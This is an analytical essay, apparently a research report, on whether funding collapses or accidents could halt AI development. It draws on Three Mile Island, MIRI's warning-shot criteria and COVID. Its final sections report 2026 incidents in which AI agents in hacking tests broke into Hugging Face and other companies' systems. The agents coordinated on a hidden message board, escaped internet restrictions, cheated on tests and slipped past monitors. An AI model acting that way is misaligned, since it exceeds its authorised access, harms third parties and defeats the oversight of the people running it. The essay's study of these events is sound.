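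### If progress reaches a plateau

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and used to lead AI research at Meta, argues that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks systems that learn mainly by predicting text do not model the physical world well enough to reason and plan as people do. If he is right, developers could multiply their spending and still fail to reach superintelligence without a different approach.

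Toby Ord expects something more limited, that progress will slow appreciably from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning (RL) turns extra compute into capability much less efficiently than pretraining did. Developers could expand RL quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they cannot keep expanding it at that rate once it costs as much as pretraining.

Recent trends suggest that AI progress has not yet plateaued. METR's November study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had doubled, and this is reflected in the company's benchmark index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi quotes METR as reporting no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR is not confident of this, because its understanding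 of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

Some of the gain might have been a one-off. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) raised the possibility that Mythos, an Anthropic model that looked like a sudden advance, had benefited from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This makes Todd's worry less pressing, though METR studied only one company.

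LeCun could accept all of these figures. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and it may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out in its account of the study. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Ord's forecast concerns 2027 and after, so fast progress in 2026 does not refute it. Still, anyone who expects a plateau within the next year must explain why METR found no sign of one inside a leading developer. A slowdown later in the decade is easier to believe, because it requires only that spending stop multiplying.

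Investors might also withdraw even without a technical plateau, as OpenAI's weak autumn suggests. A developer can improve its models without persuading customers to pay more for them, either because the improvement does not matter to them or because a rival's product is better.

### Whether AI research by AI would prevent a winter

If AI now does part of the work of improving AI, developers may be able to keep making progress with less new money. METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from its use of AI. Anthropic's own estimates were lower. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

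METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The frozen-spending example gives a rough idea of what this would mean in a winter. Suppose the pace has doubled, all the extra growth comes from better algorithms, and benchmark scores track effective compute. Growth is then 5.42 a year, of which compute contributes 1.61. If spending freezes, 76% of the growth remains and the two-year milestone takes 2.6 years instead of 3.8.

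This is the favourable case, because the AI systems that do the research also run on chips, and their ideas still have to be tested in experiments. If algorithmic progress halved, the milestone would take 4.8 years. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if each person worked that fast, the company as a whole would speed up less, because a researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may wait days for the chips to run it.

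Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether enough AI labour could make up for missing compute, using a standard economic formula for combining research labour and compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, an input that is held fixed eventually becomes a bottleneck. With ρ at −0.2 and compute held fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

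A ceiling that high would hardly matter in a winter, but it is very sensitive to ρ. If labour and compute carry equal weight, the ceiling is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which gives 32 when ρ is −0.2 and only 2 when ρ is −1. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, so the long delays they project hold only as long as AI researchers cannot substitute for compute. METR's study is some evidence that they are beginning to.

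It is not proof, because Anthropic's compute was still growing while METR studied it. Nobody has yet seen how fast AI-assisted research goes when compute stops growing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

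On balance, AI's contribution makes a winter less likely to start with a technical plateau and would soften a freeze in spending. It offers much less protection if customers refuse to pay or chip supplies stop.

### What differs from the earlier winters

The earlier AI winters began when a few sponsors lost patience with a field that had little income of its own. Anthropic alone takes in about $1.3 billion a week, which is more than the Pentagon spent on the whole Strategic Computing Initiative, without adjusting for inflation. Revenue from customers could sustain a smaller industry even if investors refused to fund further expansion.

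Today's developers can also raise money from more sources, including large technology companies, public shareholders, chip manufacturers and perhaps lenders. No single agency could end the boom by withdrawing its funding, as funders did with machine translation after the ALPAC report. But many of these sources depend on the same forecast of demand for AI, so they are less independent than they look.

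Government interest also helps protect AI development from a funding collapse. Fear of Japanese competition brought public money back into AI in the 1980s, and rivalry with China gives the American government a similar reason to rescue a failing developer or take over its work. That support could also fade, as DARPA's did in the late 1980s.

AI research is more fragile today because staying at the frontier is so expensive. A winter could end the largest training runs while hundreds of smaller projects continued. The elite laboratories of the 1970s suffered a similar loss on a much smaller scale. A new winter would interrupt work toward superintelligence more seriously than either earlier one did, because developers would lose the growth in compute that has accompanied most recent progress.

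After a collapse, developers would still have their trained models and most of the installed chips. Compute might become cheaper to rent as failed companies sold their data centres. Researchers could use it to keep improving algorithms, and when investors returned, developers could immediately apply several years of algorithmic improvements to larger training runs. Part of the delay would then disappear quickly, much as it would after a deliberate pause that leaves a compute overhang.

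## Three Mile Island and the conditions for a warning shot

People who hope that an accident will halt AI development often point to Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where one of the two reactors partly melted down in March 1979. Orders for new American reactors had already collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered no more for the rest of the century, but dozens of half-built reactors still went into service.

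### The accident and the official response

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped as steam. The instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators believed the core had enough water and cut back the emergency cooling, and the core overheated. This account comes from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

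The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. People's fear was out of proportion to that dose. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown, had opened 12 days before the accident, and for five days experts struggled in public to work out what was happening inside the reactor. Nobody knew at the time that much of the core had melted. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, thinks the state would have ordered a full evacuation if officials had known.

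The NRC stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it studied the accident. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission considered recommending a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. Carter said the country could not abandon nuclear power or stop it for long, and he urged the NRC to end its pause within six months. Two new reactors received full-power licences in 1980.

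The lasting response was regulation. The NRC required better training for operators, clearer instruments and more inspectors. From August 1980 it would not license a new reactor without a satisfactory emergency plan, which gave state and local governments a way to block one by not cooperating. The utilities also set up their own inspection body, because they realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all.

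### What stopped and what continued

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists every American reactor order and cancellation up to 2003. Its figures, grouped into four-year periods, show how much of the decline came before the accident.

| Period | Orders | Cancellations | New full-power licences | Operable reactors at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 38 | 55 |
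| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 17 | 70 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 | 10 | 78 |
| 1983–86 | 0 | 16 | 23 | 101 |
| 1987–90 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 112 |

Orders for new reactors had already fallen by 90% before the accident, and they dropped to zero after it. Cancellations rose by about 30% in the four years starting in 1979, then declined as utilities ran out of doubtful projects to cancel. The number of working reactors kept growing, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, according to Physics Today.

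Utilities that kept building paid heavily for it. Construction often took more than a decade, as Visualizing Energy's *Watch the history of nuclear power in the U.S* notes, and interest on the loans accumulated throughout. New safety rules, high interest rates and sometimes appalling workmanship all added significantly to costs. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors and spent about $10 billion on the scrapped projects, according to the trade magazine POWER. One delayed reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began, as Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* reports.

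### How much of the decline the accident caused

The slump began with the oil crisis of 1973. Rising fuel prices and inflation drained the utilities' finances and made borrowing expensive, while a recession slowed growth in demand for electricity. Nuclear plants suffered more than coal plants because they cost more to build. In 1973 the government expected more than 1,000 reactors by 2000, but by 1978 it expected 500 at most and perhaps only 200.

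Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. But they start from the goal of 1,000 plants, which the government had already given up by 1978, and the fleet kept growing until 1990.

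Experience abroad also suggests that the accident was not enough on its own to stop reactor construction. France, Japan and South Korea all brought most of their reactors into service after 1979. Their governments and utilities knew about the accident but had stronger reasons to continue, including a shortage of domestic fossil fuel.

The accident probably made it harder for the American nuclear industry to recover. Many people who had been ambivalent about nuclear power came to oppose it, opponents gained credibility, and new rules made reactors more expensive to build. Without the accident, utilities might have resumed ordering reactors when interest rates fell, or they might have bought gas plants anyway, since gas later became cheaper.

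Cappelen and colleagues overstate the case when they write that nobody has built a nuclear plant from scratch in the United States since the accident. That is true only if a "plant" means an entirely new site, because two new reactors have since been built from start to finish at Vogtle in Georgia, which already had two older ones. Vogtle 3 and 4 entered service in 2023 and 2024, about two years later than forecast in Enerdata's *US nuclear power generation reached new records 2018*. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports no new construction starts between 1977 and 2013, so the gap in construction starts began two years before the accident.

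Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence that an accident can halt a thriving industry, and stronger evidence that one can prolong a slump. An AI accident would be more likely to have a comparable effect after a funding collapse or during a technical plateau than in late 2026, when AI companies' revenue was still growing quickly.

The restraint also came without a ban. The Kemeny Commission blamed human failings more than equipment and asked for reforms. Those reforms helped make new reactors unattractive. Häggström describes a similar case, in which developers give up when heavy safety rules add to their other difficulties. To have that effect on AI, safety rules would have to cost far more, relative to expected profits, than any AI company's safety rules do now.

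### Size, blame and the easy fix

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that some policies that look politically impossible, such as a pause, may become open to discussion only after an incident. Governments respond more easily to a failure that has happened than to a forecast, but most accidents do not lead to bans.

According to Cappelen and colleagues, the odds of a ban depend on the accident's size, how clearly AI caused it and whether there is an easy fix. People will always be tempted to blame whoever used or supervised the system, and development will continue if engineers can plausibly say they have found and removed the fault.

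The cause of the Three Mile Island accident was plain, but better training and instruments were an obvious remedy. Even a large number of deaths does not always lead to a ban. Air pollution kills roughly seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet nobody has banned cars or the main sources of pollution. These deaths are spread out over time and place, and people benefit greatly from the activities that cause them.

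A larger accident is more likely to bring a halt but less likely to happen. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate this trade-off.

| Size of accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it then brings a halt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

In this example the small accident is almost certain to happen but very unlikely to cause a halt. The medium and large accidents contribute equally to the chance of a halt, although the large one is only one-sixth as likely to occur. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one causes a halt is 1 − (0.991 × 0.97 × 0.97), or about 6.8%.

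The third column is the easiest to improve without anyone getting hurt. If campaigners and officials prepared well enough to raise the medium accident's chance of bringing a halt from 0.1 to 0.2, the total would rise to about 9.6%. Ten small accidents, each with a 1% chance of bringing a halt, would together give almost the same total, assuming the tenth is as shocking as the first.

The history of Three Mile Island gives a reason to doubt Cappelen and colleagues' suggestion that near-accidents might be enough. In 1977 a similar sequence of faults began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and an operator stopped it by closing another valve. According to Walker, neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed on an effective warning that could have prevented the accident in Pennsylvania. People can also find a near miss reassuring. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the example of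 people who take the Cold War's many narrow escapes from nuclear war as evidence that the danger was never serious.

### MIRI's eight criteria

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to frontier development, proposed a more detailed test in 2026. An effective warning shot has to be likely enough to occur, and timely enough that people can still prevent the greater disaster. It should be visceral enough to make an impression, sudden enough that people experience it as a single moment, and unexpected, because an event that people had predicted gives them no reason to change their minds.

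The other three criteria concern how people respond to the event. They have to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. The event has to produce a backlash against AI development rather than make people want more AI, as some disasters would. And a worked-out policy response has to be available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

Three Mile Island met nearly all the criteria for a warning shot. The industry had regarded such an accident as almost inconceivable, and nobody could blame it on anything except nuclear power. Opponents were also ready. The Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had voted for a nuclear moratorium in 1974. The government still chose reform, which suggests that even an accident like this may not lead to a formal ban.

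MIRI doubts that the AI disasters people discuss most often would work as warning shots. A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but investigators might never connect it to AI. The pathogen might carry no sign that AI helped design it. The company whose model helped might have deleted the conversation or might prefer to conceal it, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models. The backlash against AI would probably be weak too, because people would want AI to help develop treatments and detect the next outbreak. A severe pandemic could also take up governments' attention while AI development continued.

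Military AI has the opposite difficulty, because its usefulness is obvious. The US military's Maven Smart System, which analyses sensor data and helps select targets, has an estimated 80,000 users. Its capabilities grew over years and much of its use is secret, so there was no single moment of shock. Armed robots provoke a stronger gut reaction, but there was no worldwide alarm when Ukraine reported almost 24,500 missions by unmanned ground vehicles in the first quarter of 2026. If robots are destroyed in place of soldiers being killed, many people will want their own army to buy more of them. Footage of robots suppressing a crowd in a wealthy democracy might have more effect, though the public could blame the police or the robot's manufacturer rather than the developers of the underlying AI.

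Attacks on infrastructure come closer to meeting the criteria. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, led to shortages and panic buying. Investigators can sometimes recognise AI's involvement from the speed of an attack, and the AI company may have records. But people already expect cyberattacks, so another would have to be unusually severe to change many minds. AI companies would argue that defenders need better AI. If a hostile state were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that state.

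MIRI concludes that a warning shot that produces an adequate response may never come, and that nobody should wait for one. It has an interest in that conclusion because it wants governments to act now. Its verdicts are also judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out some important cases, including mass unemployment and AI systems that escape human control. Still, the argument about military AI is hard to dismiss, because an event that frightens one government may encourage its rivals to invest.

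### COVID-19 and habituation

COVID-19 shows that a disaster may do enormous harm and still lead to little prevention. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths, by the estimates MIRI uses. Governments could have responded by stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and improving indoor air filtration, but MIRI judges that they have done surprisingly little of this.

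Gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more lethal or more transmissible, is an even clearer example. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that experts worried about laboratory leaks before the pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak caused it. Even a small chance that one did would seem to justify banning the riskiest experiments, which few researchers perform. Yet in August 2025 the research continued around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become so partisan that a ban might have been harder to pass than before.

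Members of the World Health Organization did adopt a pandemic agreement in 2025, and the United States had moved towards ending public funding for gain-of-function research, but neither measure amounts to a worldwide ban. Uncertainty about the virus's origin made a ban easier to avoid, which supports the emphasis that both Cappelen and colleagues and MIRI place on attribution.

Harm that increases gradually may produce even less response. People get used to each stage, so no single event seems to require action. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that this has already happened with AI. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in experiments, and the public has largely ignored it. People could always discount the latest result because the experiments were contrived and the behaviour was often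 rare, and a slightly more competent attempt the following year was no longer news.

A divided public may make habituation worse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that political groups now get such different information that they may not recognise the same event as a warning. Three Mile Island, by contrast, happened when most Americans got their national news from a few television networks and newspapers.

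Preparation can partly make up for a weak or ambiguous warning shot. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to argue that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to propose one. The precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who wants policy to follow from evidence, and it implies that a prepared group with different aims could use the same disaster to speed up AI development.

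### Would a dangerous AI give any warning?

A deeper objection to relying on accidents is that an AI capable of defeating humanity and planning strategically would have no reason to reveal its intentions while people could still shut it down. It would behave well until it was confident of success. On this view, the most dangerous systems would cause no intermediate disaster for people to learn from.

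Any useful warning would then have to come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI into helping make a biological weapon. The developer could say the AI was too stupid to notice the trick and that the solution is a more intelligent model. Early attempts by weak systems to deceive people or escape may also look too clumsy to be frightening.

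The reply is that weaker systems will fail first, visibly and often. Before any AI can hide its aims perfectly, many less competent ones will be doing real work. Some might embezzle money, threaten their users or try to cover up their mistakes. Enough of these failures would convince most people that there was a serious problem. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make this prediction more credible.

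Both sides can be right, because a strategic AI might stay hidden even though its predecessors did not. The outcome depends on how long failures remain visible and how developers use that time. If they only retrain each model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, they may remove the warning signs without removing the cause. Engineers traced the accident at Three Mile Island to a valve and a misleading indicator, but AI developers usually cannot say exactly what went wrong inside a model.

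The period may also be short compared with the time governments need. The NRC took 17 months after the accident to issue its emergency-planning rule, and reactors did not become more powerful in the meantime. At the pace of METR's original chart, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 19-fold in that time.

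## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and OpenAI's pauses

During 2026, AI agents from several developers entered computer systems without authorisation. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. Many of the agents that did this were taking hacking tests, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model could be. In response, OpenAI twice paused some of its work and Anthropic suspended some of its own, but most of that work resumed within weeks.

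### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious break-in was in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in those training runs were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with each other. Some found ways to do both through an internal server that stores software packages, where they left each other messages.

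A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later dealt with it did not know about the message board. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

In ExploitGym, the test behind the attack, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. Over the next few days a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of its servers. They took a limited amount of private data and the credentials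 for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under test, also copied private test data into a public dataset. Between 13 and 19 July agents took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. One agent held back because the attack looked unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

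The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method used. But some agents had read online that the test does check it, and they told the others.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the company was not monitoring these tests in that way. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

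OpenAI may also have trained the agents to behave like this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and some received rewards after doing so. One agent assigned to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a reward.

### Break-ins by other developers' agents

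Anthropic's models had entered real systems before OpenAI's did, but Anthropic found out later. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* describes the incidents, which went back to April and which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, hosted by an outside firm, were online. In several runs, Claude's fictional target shared its name with a real web domain. Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, recognised that the system was real and continued.

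In another run, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into an application, worked out that the application was real and stopped.

Irregular, a firm in Tel Aviv, hosted the tests. On 4 and 5 August, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in tests run by the same firm. Google confirmed on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. Google had notified the companies and the federal authorities but not the public, because Gemini stopped each time.

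Outsiders also discovered some of OpenAI's incidents. In early September, researchers reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had known about the episode without disclosing it, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

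On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for retrieving data from the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

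By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The number is hard to interpret because it covers anything from a stray post to a break-in.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

The table lists the main suspensions at OpenAI and Anthropic between July and October.

| What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | From July; OpenAI restored it case by case | Customer products |
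| OpenAI's RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training, evaluations and other research |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs to test the safeguards |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Less capable models and probably customer access |
| Anthropic's external hacking tests and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments | Other training |

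People usually call the first three rows together the August pause, because OpenAI described them on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's reasons were the Hugging Face attack and evidence that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules. Many Astra workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and safety research moved first.

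The two-week pause applied to RL training of models that OpenAI meant to release, a narrower scope than the headlines suggested. That wording excludes pretraining and RL training of purely experimental models, although an experimental model had led the attack. OpenAI had quarantined that model and put other restrictions on research that used tools. In September OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

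OpenAI ended the two-week pause after it strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring to more work. The largest RL run had to wait for evidence from smaller runs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the large run's restart to 28 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, according to AFP, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause.

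Experts told Fortune that the computing cost of investigating the attack was probably $4–15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so even the higher figure is a little over three hours' revenue. The delays to research surely cost more, but OpenAI has not said how much.

The new monitoring could slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitored work takes about 20% more computing. If all its work were monitored, the same chips would produce one-sixth less research. With training compute growing fivefold a year, OpenAI would make up that loss in about six weeks. The real delay is smaller because much of the work needs no monitoring.

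### The incident of 20 September

A month after announcing these safeguards, OpenAI found that an agent had got around them. In a training run, the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not allowed to use the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 containing clues from the task and four about how to get wider access to the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report at length.

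Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have suffered any harm. The incident matters more because it exposed flaws in the repairs. Monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to ynet's *גם ההגנות לא הספיקו*. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any run if they could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes.

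OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. "With tool-use" could describe only inference or all three activities. If it describes all three, pretraining could have continued, since it does not involve tools. When OpenAI ended the pause, it announced the return of RL training and "internal inference", which fits this reading and also suggests that customers never lost access.

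In a 23 October statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. This counts from 20 September, when staff stopped the first run. The wider pause came later. Condon places that decision within hours of the 25 September disclosure, which would mean that most of the work stopped for only about six days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, but this is probably a mistake, since it fits neither OpenAI's report nor the 11 days.

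OpenAI had required further security testing and confirmation that the gap was closed before training could resume. For the tests, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. It also barred its frontier training runs from the live internet until better safeguards exist, so agents now practise searching on stored copies of web pages.

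OpenAI itself judged that it had met the conditions. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

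### A shelved release and Anthropic's suspensions

During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the model did not require OpenAI to stop the research behind it, and by the end of November the company was selling GPT-6.2.

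Anthropic stopped less of its work than OpenAI. In its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Training could continue in its other RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. The Indian Express reported that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October.

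Shortly before OpenAI announced its own restriction, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal tests. Its models had exploited weaknesses in websites and submitted forms they should not have. In one case, a calculation tool on a university's website returned an error, so Claude broke into the server and ran the calculation there. Anthropic called the actual effects of these incidents minimal, according to ynet.

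### Were the break-ins a warning shot?

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but it was a weak one by MIRI's eight criteria.

The break-ins meet the first criterion, likelihood, because they happened. They were also timely, since people could still shut the agents down once they noticed them. Attribution is unusually clear for the main attack, because OpenAI has published its agents' messages and says no human directed the agents. It is less clear elsewhere. For example, Meta blamed its incident on a mistake by Irregular, which makes the event sound like a fault in the test equipment.

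The break-ins were not visceral, because nobody died, no essential service failed, and the agents took limited data from a company most people have never heard of. Hundreds of agents organised themselves into what some of them called a "swarm", which is eerie, but few people will read the reports that describe it.

The public experienced the break-ins gradually rather than as one sudden event. The main attack lasted several days, and the companies disclosed the incidents piecemeal between July and October. Google's became public about four months after it happened.

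Hugging Face described the July attack as the first fully autonomous cyberattack, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. The break-ins were less surprising to researchers, who had known for at least a decade that AI systems cheat to get higher rewards, and to the public, which was already used to hacking. By late September, people were no longer very surprised when an agent got past its restrictions.

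Lawmakers and technical experts pressed the companies to slow down, and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington at the end of November, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". His government's main domestic response was a voluntary accord with the leading companies.

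The last criterion, a worked-out policy response, was only partly met. Companies had practical repairs ready, such as cutting internet access, but governments had no comparable plan for limiting the models themselves. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI system may exceed human ability before restrictions should apply, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

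Cappelen and colleagues ask whether there is an easy fix, and that probably explains more of the response than any of these factors. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions ChatGPT customers get. An engineer can reasonably conclude that the test conditions were at fault and improve them. The September incident is evidence that this diagnosis is too simple, because the agent still looked for a way out under stricter controls, and OpenAI says its training already penalised the behaviour.

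### Growing restraint or growing tolerance

One interpretation is that each incident makes companies more willing to stop. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described an earlier pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a single model trained for long tasks, then restored limited access after adding safeguards. The August pause covered RL training of several models, and the September one covered nearly everything OpenAI's most capable models did with tools. The September incident did far less harm than the July attack but led to a broader pause, which suggests that OpenAI had become less tolerant of risk.

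OpenAI now expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Anthropic went further in November by delaying pretraining without an incident to prompt it. Both companies now let outside evaluators see some of their internal work, which would help if they ever had to prove to each other that they had stopped.

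The opposite interpretation is that companies are learning to tolerate break-ins. After each one, OpenAI found the weakness, repaired it and carried on. The pauses became broader but not longer, and research that did not depend on the paused work continued. At the pace of METR's original chart, the length of tasks AI can do grows by only about 6% in 11 days.

Much of the wider response also aimed to make agents safe enough to keep using. After the July attack, Nvidia led the formation of an alliance of more than 100 organisations to write security standards for agents. Tech Policy Press' *The real lesson of OpenAI's rogue agent isn't alignment* argues that securing agents will take the kind of cooperation between companies that has long kept the internet running. Such work would reduce the harm from future break-ins and remove one of the reasons for stopping development.

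There are also signs that people are getting used to reports of this kind. In July, before most of the year's disclosures, TheZvi wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a post about the long-running model, that people had become numb to them.

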